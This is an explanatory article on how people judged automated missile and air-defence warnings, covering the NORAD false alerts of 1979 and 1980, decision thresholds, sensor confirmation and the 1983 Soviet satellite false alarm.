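# Human judgment of automated attack warnings in nuclear and air-defence crises

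## How an automated attack warning reaches a person who must decide

Armed forces rely on sensors and computers to detect attacks that move too fast for people to discover unaided. These systems produce an attack warning, a message on a display that missiles or hostile aircraft are on their way. One person or a handful of people then has minutes or seconds to judge whether the message is true and decide how to respond.

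Several times the warning was false. In 1979 and 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent, displayed Soviet missile attacks that did not exist. A Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles in 1983, and in 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled a missile's. Nobody fired a weapon in response to these warnings, but people have fired in air defence, where the warning concerns an aircraft close by. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American Patriot missile batteries shot down British and American aircraft in 2003, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

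A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. A miss is a real attack that nobody recognises, or acts on, in time. The people who receive warnings have to guard against both, and how well they can do so depends largely on the path a warning takes to reach them and how long it takes to arrive.

### From the satellite to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated the American network's failures that year, describes how the network detects an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's motor shortly after launch, and the system compares its signature with those of Soviet missiles observed earlier. Some minutes later, ground-based radars detect the missile itself. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars are designed to detect intercontinental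 missiles, and the Pave Paws radars are designed to detect missiles launched from submarines off the coasts.

Satellite sensors and radars respond to different physical effects, so reflected sunlight can mislead a satellite without affecting the radars. Independent confirmation is useful because the second source does not fail in the same ways as the first.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, traces the signal from the sensor to NORAD's commander. The sensor passes the signal to a ground station, whose computer interprets it and shows the result to an operator. The computer then sends a message to the command posts, where staff check that the station sent it. At NORAD's headquarters under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, one team calls the sensor sites while another checks whether the object is one of more than 4,000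 already in space. Others look for solar activity and for intelligence about planned launches. NORAD's commander combines these findings into an assessment with high or low confidence. High confidence requires detections from more than one family of sensors.

NORAD was one of four main command posts. The others were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its alternate in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to all four, and NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD. Data from the remaining radars reached SAC only through NORAD.

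Duty officers were the first to read these displays. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes the Pentagon centre of the 1960s as an information and communications hub, where a team of mid-ranking officers kept watch around the clock under a general or admiral. The president and the secretary of defense normally worked elsewhere, so the watch team had to contact them.

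A warning moved up through three levels of conference. When data were ambiguous or threatening, the duty officers of the four posts joined a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces. The third, the missile attack conference, included the president. Nobody had convened one when Hart and Goldwater wrote, or when Marsh finished her thesis five years later.

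All of this happens inside the decision window, the time between a warning and the last moment when a response can still take effect. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. A missile launched from a submarine takes between 4 and 15 minutes by Marsh's figures, depending on the firing position and tactics. The window is shorter than the flight because detecting the missile takes up the first part of the flight, and sending and carrying out orders takes up the last. Marsh's figures for these stages are estimates from a model, since nobody has ever timed a real attack.

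| Stage in Marsh's model | Intercontinental missile (30-minute flight) | Submarine-launched missile (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|
| Second type of sensor detects the missile | 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch | 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch |
| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | about 30 seconds later | about 30 seconds later |
| Time left for the president, if firing back takes 3 minutes | 17 to 21 minutes | 0 to 3 minutes |
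| Time left for the president, if firing back takes 6 minutes | 14 to 18 minutes | none |

Marsh thought firing back would more realistically take six minutes, because a real launch order would cause shock and disbelief. If so, a president who waits for the radars to confirm a submarine attack would have no time left to fire back before impact.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, to say that a warning system had detected a submarine missile off Oregon. Odom later told his superior that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

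### From the radar to the firing key

On a warship or in a missile battery, the same steps take place within one room or vehicle. The radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. A computer joins successive echoes from one object into a track, the combat system's record of that object. Each track has its own number and gives the object's position, speed and altitude. Units that work together exchange tracks over a data link, so a crew may see aircraft on its screen that its own radar has not detected.

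The crew then tries to find out whose aircraft it is. They use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers a challenge with a code. Armed forces encrypt their codes, so a valid military reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Airliners answer only civil challenges, but military aircraft can answer those too. The lack of a reply proves little, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code.

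Operators or software classify the aircraft as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, using the IFF result, the track's speed, height and course, and any answer to radio calls. The officer with authority to fire, usually the captain on a ship, decides whether to do so under rules of engagement that set out when force is lawful. If the order is to fire, an operator releases the weapon.

An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers seven and a half nautical miles a minute, so it reaches a ship 45 nautical miles away in six minutes, and the captain has to decide well before then. A sea-skimming anti-ship missile travelling at 300 metres a second comes over the radar horizon about 25 kilometres from the ship and hits less than a minute and a half later.

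Air defence differs from the nuclear chain in two other ways. A ship's captain both judges whether the attack is real and decides how to respond. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating these two jobs for nuclear attack and met no disagreement in the Defense Department, although hardly anyone had formally studied the question. The default action, meaning what the system or crew does if nobody decides in time, can also differ. In the American nuclear chain, nothing launches without a human order. Some air-defence systems have an automatic mode that fires the weapon unless an operator stops it, so a slow or absent decision has the same result as a decision to shoot.

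### Why a sensitive system raises false alarms

A warning and the facts can combine in four ways.

| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct rejection |

The same table applies to the machine, which raises an alarm or stays silent, and to the person, who accepts or dismisses the alarm. A duty officer who dismisses the machine's false alarm makes a correct rejection.

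Suppose that rocket motors register between 6 and 10 on some scale of brightness, and glints of sunlight between 1 and 7. An alarm set to go off at 6 detects every rocket, but also the brightest glints. Setting it just above 7 excludes the glints but misses the faintest rockets. No setting removes both errors while the two ranges overlap. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem" for the satellites, which must not miss a launch or swamp the command posts with false alarms. A better sensor narrows the overlap, and a second sensor of another type can help distinguish rockets from glints where the ranges still overlap.

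As a result, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, about physical events the sensors had picked up or changes to the sensors themselves. They held another 147 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America (78 in 1979 and 69 from January to June 1980), and none of the detections was an attack.

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to Carter in a memorandum, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), that the duty officers' conferences regularly dealt with Soviet test launches. The officers dismissed most of these quickly because the missiles were heading in a harmless direction. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference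 Call on Missile Warning*). In such cases the sensors had correctly detected a launch, so the count of 147 conferences is evidence of how often warnings of this kind turn out to be real attacks (the base rate), but weak evidence of how often the equipment failed.

### When a warning justifies action

Whether to act depends on the probability of an attack and on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C_false the loss from acting on a false alarm, and C_miss the loss from ignoring a real attack. Both losses are measured against what the right decision would have brought. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false, since it is a mistake only if there is no attack. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when

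p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Starting bomber engines is a precautionary step, meaning a reversible action taken on a warning, unlike firing a weapon. If the fuel and disruption of a false start count as a loss of 1 and the loss of the bombers on the ground counts as 2,000 (both figures are invented), the threshold is 1/2,001, or 0.05 per cent. The ratio is very different for firing nuclear missiles. A launch on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Holding fire during a real attack may lose the land-based missiles, but submarines at sea could still retaliate. If the first loss is twice the second, the threshold is two thirds.

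The conference counts give a rough value for p. None of the 147 cases was an attack, but that does not prove that the chance is zero. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here gives 1/149, or 0.67 per cent. That is easily high enough to justify starting the bombers' engines, but far too low to justify firing. SAC's practice was consistent with this estimate. Brown told Carter that the bombers' alert status had to go up on any missile warning, however unlikely the warning might look afterwards.

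The estimate is rough. Marsh obtained NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which total 999 conferences on possible threats and no attacks. The same rule gives 1/1,001 for these figures. The rule also treats all detections alike, although an attack is more likely during a crisis than at other times.

A more serious objection is that the case for starting the engines as a precaution depends on the other side not reacting. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts that in 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, and an unnamed official would not rule it out. If that danger makes starting the engines on a false warning twenty times as harmful, the probability of attack needed to justify starting them rises to about 1 per cent, and a single unconfirmed warning no longer meets that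 threshold.

### What a second sensor adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change p. The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is an attack divided by its probability if there isn't.

Suppose the odds of an attack after a satellite warning are 1 to 148, and that a radar would report missiles heading for North America in 95 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false satellite warnings. If the radar reports missiles, the likelihood ratio is 95, so the odds become 95 to 148 and p rises from 0.67 to 39 per cent. If the radar reports nothing when it should have detected any missiles, the ratio is 0.05/0.99 and p drops to about 1 in 2,900. That is below the threshold for the engines, so the crews can shut them down.

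Even when two sensors agree, p, the probability that the attack is real, stays below the two thirds needed for firing. If the radar wrongly agreed in only one case in a thousand, p would reach 87 per cent, which is above that threshold. The decision therefore depends heavily on how often the radar wrongly agrees, which is hard to know because both sensors rarely mislead at once.

The calculation fails if the two sources share a fault. Suppose a fifth of the satellite's false warnings come from a defect that also makes the radar display report missiles. The chance that the radar agrees with a false satellite warning is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21 per cent instead of 1. The likelihood ratio falls from 95 to 4.6, and p is only 3 per cent after both displays report an attack. If all the false warnings came from the shared defect, agreement would not be evidence of an attack.

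Marsh's estimate of the danger assumes that the two warning systems fail independently. She took a rate of one serious false alarm a year from the record and calculated how long it would take for two false alarms on different sensor types to overlap for the three minutes needed to fire back. For intercontinental missiles, she got about 19,000 years. If one false alarm in a hundred came from a fault common to both systems, the expected wait would be about a century.

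People may fail to use a second source of evidence even when they have one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it against other evidence, and experimenters have studied it in simulated cockpits and control rooms. An officer with this bias accepts the first display and ignores the base rate and the second sensor. A colleague who reads the same screen doesn't provide independent confirmation, because an error on the screen misleads them both. In June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment put false missile counts on the display used by SAC's duty officers, but they could check the counts against data that came directly from the sensors.

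## The false alerts at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, four missile warnings went beyond the duty officers to a threat assessment conference. Missiles that the Soviet Union fired in an exercise triggered the one in March 1980, and the other three were false alarms.

The October warning, which led to the four o'clock call to Odom, came from a single radar. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his superior, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported a missile "with high confidence" and predicted that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should then have started a higher-level call including Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Odom wrote that the officers had considered starting one.

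Hart and Goldwater later attributed the warning to an old rocket body, but two days after the call, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still undetermined. A falling Soviet space object had come to seem less likely, and the radar's software should have recognised one.

### The simulated raid of 9 November 1979

The November alarm appeared at several command posts at once and looked like a mass attack. NORAD's computer system, 427M, had come into service that year, and programmers were still writing software for it. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for this work but did not get the money. According to conference slides by Travaglini, the programmers therefore worked in a partitioned section of the live network. The U.S. Space Force says the plan for November was to test new warning software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup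 system. But the simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's live display, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

The most detailed account is Brown's, written for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid while the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference. Officers at the Pentagon and SAC noticed in less than a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles shown on NORAD's display.

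The timings below are Brown's, except for the three and eight minutes, which come from *NORAD Selected Chronology*, a list of events on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the Pentagon notice signs that do not fit a real mass attack |
| About 1 minute | Staff at NORAD begin to notice inconsistencies |
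| About 3 minutes | The simulated data stop entering the live system |
| Less than 6 minutes | The threat assessment conference judges the warning false |
| About 8 minutes | NORAD gives its assessment that no attack is under way |

By then NORAD had alerted its interceptors and launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had taken off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the secretary of defense. Brown told Carter that people had made mistakes and that the rules for launching both kinds of aircraft needed revision. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these incidents, later pointed out that there had been no earlier alert.

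Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews were sent to their planes. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the launch centres for the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's statement contradicts Wright's account but is compatible with PBS's, since a launch centre can receive a warning without being ordered to act.

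Brown had better access to the facts, but he was also supplying the administration with talking points for Congress and the press. His account may be incomplete. By June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack. If those instructions already applied in November 1979, either SAC's officers held back because they had seen the inconsistencies, or they alerted the bombers and Brown left it out.

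### How sure NORAD was

Popular accounts often credit the outcome to sceptical officers. Wright suggests that they doubted the warning from the start because tension between the United States and the Soviet Union was low. But according to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. If so, the command responsible for assessing attacks was wrong even after it had time to check.

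The headline is probably missing the word "no". In the FAS chronology, NORAD was confident after eight minutes that "no strategic attack was underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the same interval in nearly the same words, so it probably draws on the same chronology and adds little. Brown's account is better evidence, because if the conference had dismissed the warning within six minutes, NORAD is unlikely to have endorsed it at eight. A NORAD commander who believed an attack was underway would also have had strong reason to bring in the president, but nobody convened the conference used to do that.

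NORAD officers told Senator Hart in December that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the outset. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and Brown wrote that the staff could not identify the error immediately. In both accounts, though, the officers doubted the warning within minutes.

According to Brown, the officers doubted the display because the sensors contradicted it. He did not mention relations with Moscow. Low tension would have been a good reason to consider an attack unlikely at the start, but it could not have shown that this warning was false. Working satellites and radars could show that, if officers checked them.

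### The wrong tape and the night call

The data behind the 1979 false alert came from software that was testing the 427M computers, and nobody could explain how they passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, then the commander, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The familiar story that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer goes back to Pentagon briefings for reporters in 1979, and both PBS and Wright repeat it. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

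Better procedures could have dealt with the problem if a technician had simply picked up the wrong tape, but the same thing might happen again if test data had entered the live system by a route that engineers could not retrace. Brown had told Carter in November that a rule against connecting the test computer without advance coordination and warning had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence.

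Within four months of the November incident, test data entered the system as real twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, the computer of a new West Coast radar that was not yet in service processed a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day, a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia released test data as real. NORAD had told every user about the second test 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open, so everyone concerned knew about the error at once. No forces reacted to either event. The new precautions made the error easy to recognise but did not keep test data out of the system. A week later, Hartinger assured the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November incident.

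The best-known story about the November alert may describe a different event. Robert Gates, who had served on Carter's National Security Council staff, published it in his 1996 memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and make sure that SAC's planes were taking off. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates attributed the false alert to exercise tapes.

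Only the cause in Gates's story clearly fits the November alert. The conference on 9 November dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, which leaves little time for three calls. Brown's account and the FAS chronology do not give the time of day. UPI (2019) puts the alarm at 3 a.m., but that hour may come from Gates's story.

The false alert of 3 June 1980 fits better in several respects. It began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time and lasted half an hour, and the missile counts on the screens included 200, 220 and 2,020. Odom followed that night's conference call and described it to Brzezinski as "Eerie". But the command posts had already decided the data were false when the conference began, and an officer who knew that is unlikely to have reported an all-out attack. Odom had also taken a real night call on 3 October 1979, and Brzezinski or Gates may have combined parts of all three incidents.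 The evidence is too weak to settle the date or to support the usual claim that Brzezinski came within a minute of waking Carter on 9 November.

### Brezhnev's protest

The American press reported the November alert within days. On 14 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to Carter. Brezhnev called the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly concerned about reports that nobody had told Carter, Brown or any other responsible official during the alert. A few weeks later Hart, who sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked NORAD whether Carter and Brown had been told.

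In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. NATO was about to decide whether to station new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and he expected Moscow to use the incident to stir up street protests. Odom wanted a sharp reply, but Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, saw no need to reply at all. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside this argument. Shulman thought the United States could not really fault the Soviet Union for worrying. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

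The administration replied anyway on 4 December, when a State Department official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered two weeks later that its concern had been "profound and natural". Odom inferred Brezhnev's motive from the message's tone and its similarity to comments by the Soviet news agency, but the message could have been both sincere and useful as propaganda.

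### The chip that wrote 2s

The false alerts of 1980 came from the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In late May, an integrated circuit in the minicomputer that prepared the messages began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and stayed clear, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

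The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and a different figure appeared at the Pentagon's alternate command post. Nobody acted on either figure, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes this incident and the two that followed.

On 3 June SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later the number increased, to 200 according to Brown. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no launches. Less than two minutes after the missiles first appeared, SAC nonetheless ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as its rules required. The display soon cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes into the incident, SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. After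 twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, then another 220 that had supposedly already landed.

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. From interviews with Air Force personnel, Hart and Goldwater learned that the officers had relied on three observations:

- The sensors had not detected any missiles.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern or sequence of a real attack.
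- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The second and third observations depended on the fault being random. In November every post had received a simulation designed to look like a Soviet attack, and sensor data showed that it was false. If the chip had sent the same plausible number to every screen in June, sensor data would again have been the main evidence against it. NORAD's clear screen would have helped, but officers elsewhere would have had to decide which of the two displays to believe.

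The incident continued after the warning was judged false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to close the matter and make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. Under the conference's rules, however, Pacific Command automatically prepared its airborne command post for take-off. NORAD's commander then confirmed that there was no threat, but the aircraft took off anyway and stayed up for several hours. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's emergency aircraft had meanwhile taxied into position at Andrews, where the Pentagon's watch officer held it. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), also lists an incorrect report from Atlantic Command of submarine missiles. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

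Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognised the error. They asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. A false alarm makes officers more likely to miss a real attack soon afterwards, because those who are looking for a technical fault may treat the first real reports as more stray data.

To find the fault, NORAD tried to reproduce it by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, while they were still connected to SAC, with new software to catch any repetition. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, the software failed to identify it, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Crews again ran to their bombers and started the engines.

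This time the officers contained the false alert sooner. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the incident did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference and that the president's aircraft did not move. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, a press report from that week, says it took three minutes to expose each of the June errors. Officers could plausibly have recognized the errors that quickly, but the alerts themselves lasted much longer.

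The chip explanation was less certain than newspaper stories about a 46-cent part suggested. Several laboratories tested the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins, and one contractor concluded that it had caused the June events. In July, however, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### What NORAD and SAC changed

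The repairs dealt with the way messages left NORAD as well as with the faulty part.

| Weakness in June 1980 | Change |
|---|---|
| The minicomputer corrupted messages after the main computer had processed the data | NORAD switched to its backup computer and added checks that the outgoing message matched the original data |
| Routine line checks had the same format as attack warnings | Line checks now carried only the status of the line, with no missile counts |
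| NORAD could not see what the other posts were receiving | NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm for any message that reported missiles |
| The posts had to telephone each other to compare displays | The posts kept a secure voice line open continuously |
| Engineers tested equipment on the live system | NORAD opened a separate test site, the kind of facility it had earlier failed to get funded |
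| SAC alerted its bombers on any indication of attack | SAC's duty officer first compared NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions |

The change at SAC mattered most for human judgment. Before June, an officer who saw that the sensors contradicted NORAD still had to start the engines. Under the new rule, his response depended on that comparison. According to Budura, SAC would not raise its readiness until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors' own data supported it.

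The comparison takes time, but the delay may be short, since officers at SAC needed less than a minute to find the inconsistencies in November. Even a minute is a large part of the time available if a submarine fires from close to the coast, because the bombers have to be well away from their bases when the missiles arrive. SAC accepted a slightly higher risk of losing bombers in return for fewer alerts that might weaken its crews' trust or alarm Moscow. Nobody had come close to firing, and SAC was now asking for confirmation even before a precautionary step. This was much harder to justify than requiring confirmation before firing.

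### Whether the human safeguards were enough

After the November incident, Brown told Carter that the warning system was "fundamentally sound" and that its design allowed human judgment to override a computer's mistakes. The new failures in June further weakened his confidence in the computers. He called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. In a second June memorandum, which Time quoted when the National Security Archive released it, he accepted that the automated parts of the system would sometimes mislead but still saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

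Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been at all close to starting a nuclear war on 3 and 6 June, because people had correctly evaluated the machines' errors. They also defended the decision to start the bombers' engines as prudent, since many more orders would have been needed before any bomber flew to a target. The record supports them. None of these incidents went beyond a threat assessment conference, and officers identified each error while every step they had taken was still reversible.

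According to the National Security Archive's summary of *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan objected that a Soviet missile test during one of the false alerts, or a political crisis, could have made officers more nervous and led them to launch the bombers or worse. Such a test would have removed the best evidence that the alarm was false, because the sensors would have detected real missiles. It might have resembled the Soviet launches of March 1980, when the possible impact area of one missile included part of North America.

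By a rough estimate, such a coincidence was unlikely in any one incident. If the 69 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted for the first half of 1980 had occurred at random, the chance of one beginning within a given half-hour would have been about 0.8 per cent (69 × 30 minutes divided by the 262,080 minutes in those six months). Most would not have resembled the false display closely enough to seem to confirm it. However, the risk adds up over many incidents, and the estimate would not hold in a crisis, when exercises and alerts might come close together.

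Sagan also thought the false alarms were symptoms of deeper problems in the command system's design. He argued that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, and so persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. He treated the incidents as "normal accidents", failures that complex systems will produce from time to time however carefully people run them.

Brown only partly fits the description, since he warned Carter in July that another, unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, which is close to Sagan's own view. But the sequence of events supports Sagan's argument about learning. In November Brown declared a recurrence impossible, and in March test data got through twice. Hartinger then promised stringent safeguards, and eleven weeks later a different part of the same system began reporting missiles. Each repair dealt with the last fault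 but left a basic weakness in place, because the line checks still had the same format as an attack warning.

Senators Hart and Goldwater found organisational problems in the warning system. Four Air Force commands shared its management, and the Pentagon bought its computers under the same rules as payroll machines. The system that entered service in 1979 was based on a 1968 design. The senators found no evidence that the divided management had contributed to the June alerts, so their findings support Sagan's general diagnosis more than his explanation of these particular failures.

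Bruce Blair, another scholar of nuclear command, argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that American war plans had weakened an older safeguard in the late 1970s by including an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. Previously, a president would have had confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already taken place. Under the new option, the warning system would have to supply that confirmation within minutes. Wright argues for removing the option because submarines could retaliate even if an attack destroyed every land-based missile, so the gain from launching early does not justify the risk of a mistake.

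Brown based his confidence on duty officers who compared screens, telephoned one another and had the authority only to take precautions. Blair was concerned about a president having to decide, on those officers' advice, whether to launch. None of the false alerts reached Carter while it was in progress, so they provide no direct evidence of how he would have judged one.

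## The Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning computer signalled that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. American officers had identified the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 by checking their displays against satellites and radars, but Petrov had only the satellite system's data and had to decide before radar could have detected any missiles.

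*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear accidents as "virtually nonexistent", so accounts of the 1983 alarm rest on memoirs and interviews. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, made the incident public in a 1993 memoir. Petrov then gave interviews for about twenty years, including one in 2006 to David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) contains the best-known account. The accounts conflict on several important points.

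### Tension in September 1983

Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack for more than two years. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. In January 1983, by then the Soviet leader, he told a West German politician that the Pershing II missiles NATO planned to station in Europe could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. That spring, US Navy aircraft probably flew over Soviet-held islands in the Pacific while practising bombing runs, and Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border again. In June he warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching a "red line" of war through miscalculation, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

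On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, and killed all 269 people on board. According to an account by Chatham House, a London research institute, the airliner had strayed towards the Kamchatka Peninsula because of a mistake with its autopilot. Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane nearby, which also had four engines under its wings. When the two aircraft crossed paths, the operators lost track of the military plane and picked up the airliner instead. The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, reported that the aircraft had flashing lights, but the ground controllers did not reconsider, and he received the order to fire.

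The shootdown gave people at Petrov's centre another reason to expect an American attack. If the tension made an attack ten times as likely, an alarm that normally had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real would have had about a 1 in 100 chance. Petrov told the Danish journalist Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*, that the military had also taught its officers to believe the Americans might easily decide to attack. Chatham House cites the alarm as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may describe the mood in Moscow, but Petrov rejected the warning despite these reasons to believe it.

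### How sunlight looked like five missiles

The alarm came from a satellite system called Oko, the Russian for "eye". Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, used the satellites' orbits, the physics of rocket exhaust and public information to work out how it operated. Each satellite followed an elongated orbit between 1,200 and about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe and viewed the American missile fields from there almost edge-on. American satellites looked down on the whole Earth, as PBS explains, while Oko satellites watched the planet's rim, where the hot exhaust of a rising missile would soon stand out against black space.

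The satellites also had to screen out sunlight reflected off clouds. Forden and his co-authors believe a filter let through only a narrow band of infrared light, at a wavelength of either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust emit strongly at these wavelengths. The same gases in cold air absorb this light, so reflected sunlight faded on its long path through the lower atmosphere.

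The exhaust also appeared faint while the missile was still low. At a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, the satellite could not detect it until the missile had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, and at 4.3 micrometres, not until 30 to 40 kilometres. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning in return for fewer false alarms.

On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was nearing the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculated that it was then in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field. They infer that high clouds over Malmstrom, which would have been above most of the absorbing air, reflected sunlight into the sensor. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, and the satellite's viewing angle normally suppressed sunlight, but near the equinox the angles allowed the clouds to act as mirrors and send a much brighter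 beam towards the satellite. As one cloud after another began to reflect light, the computer counted more launches, up to five.

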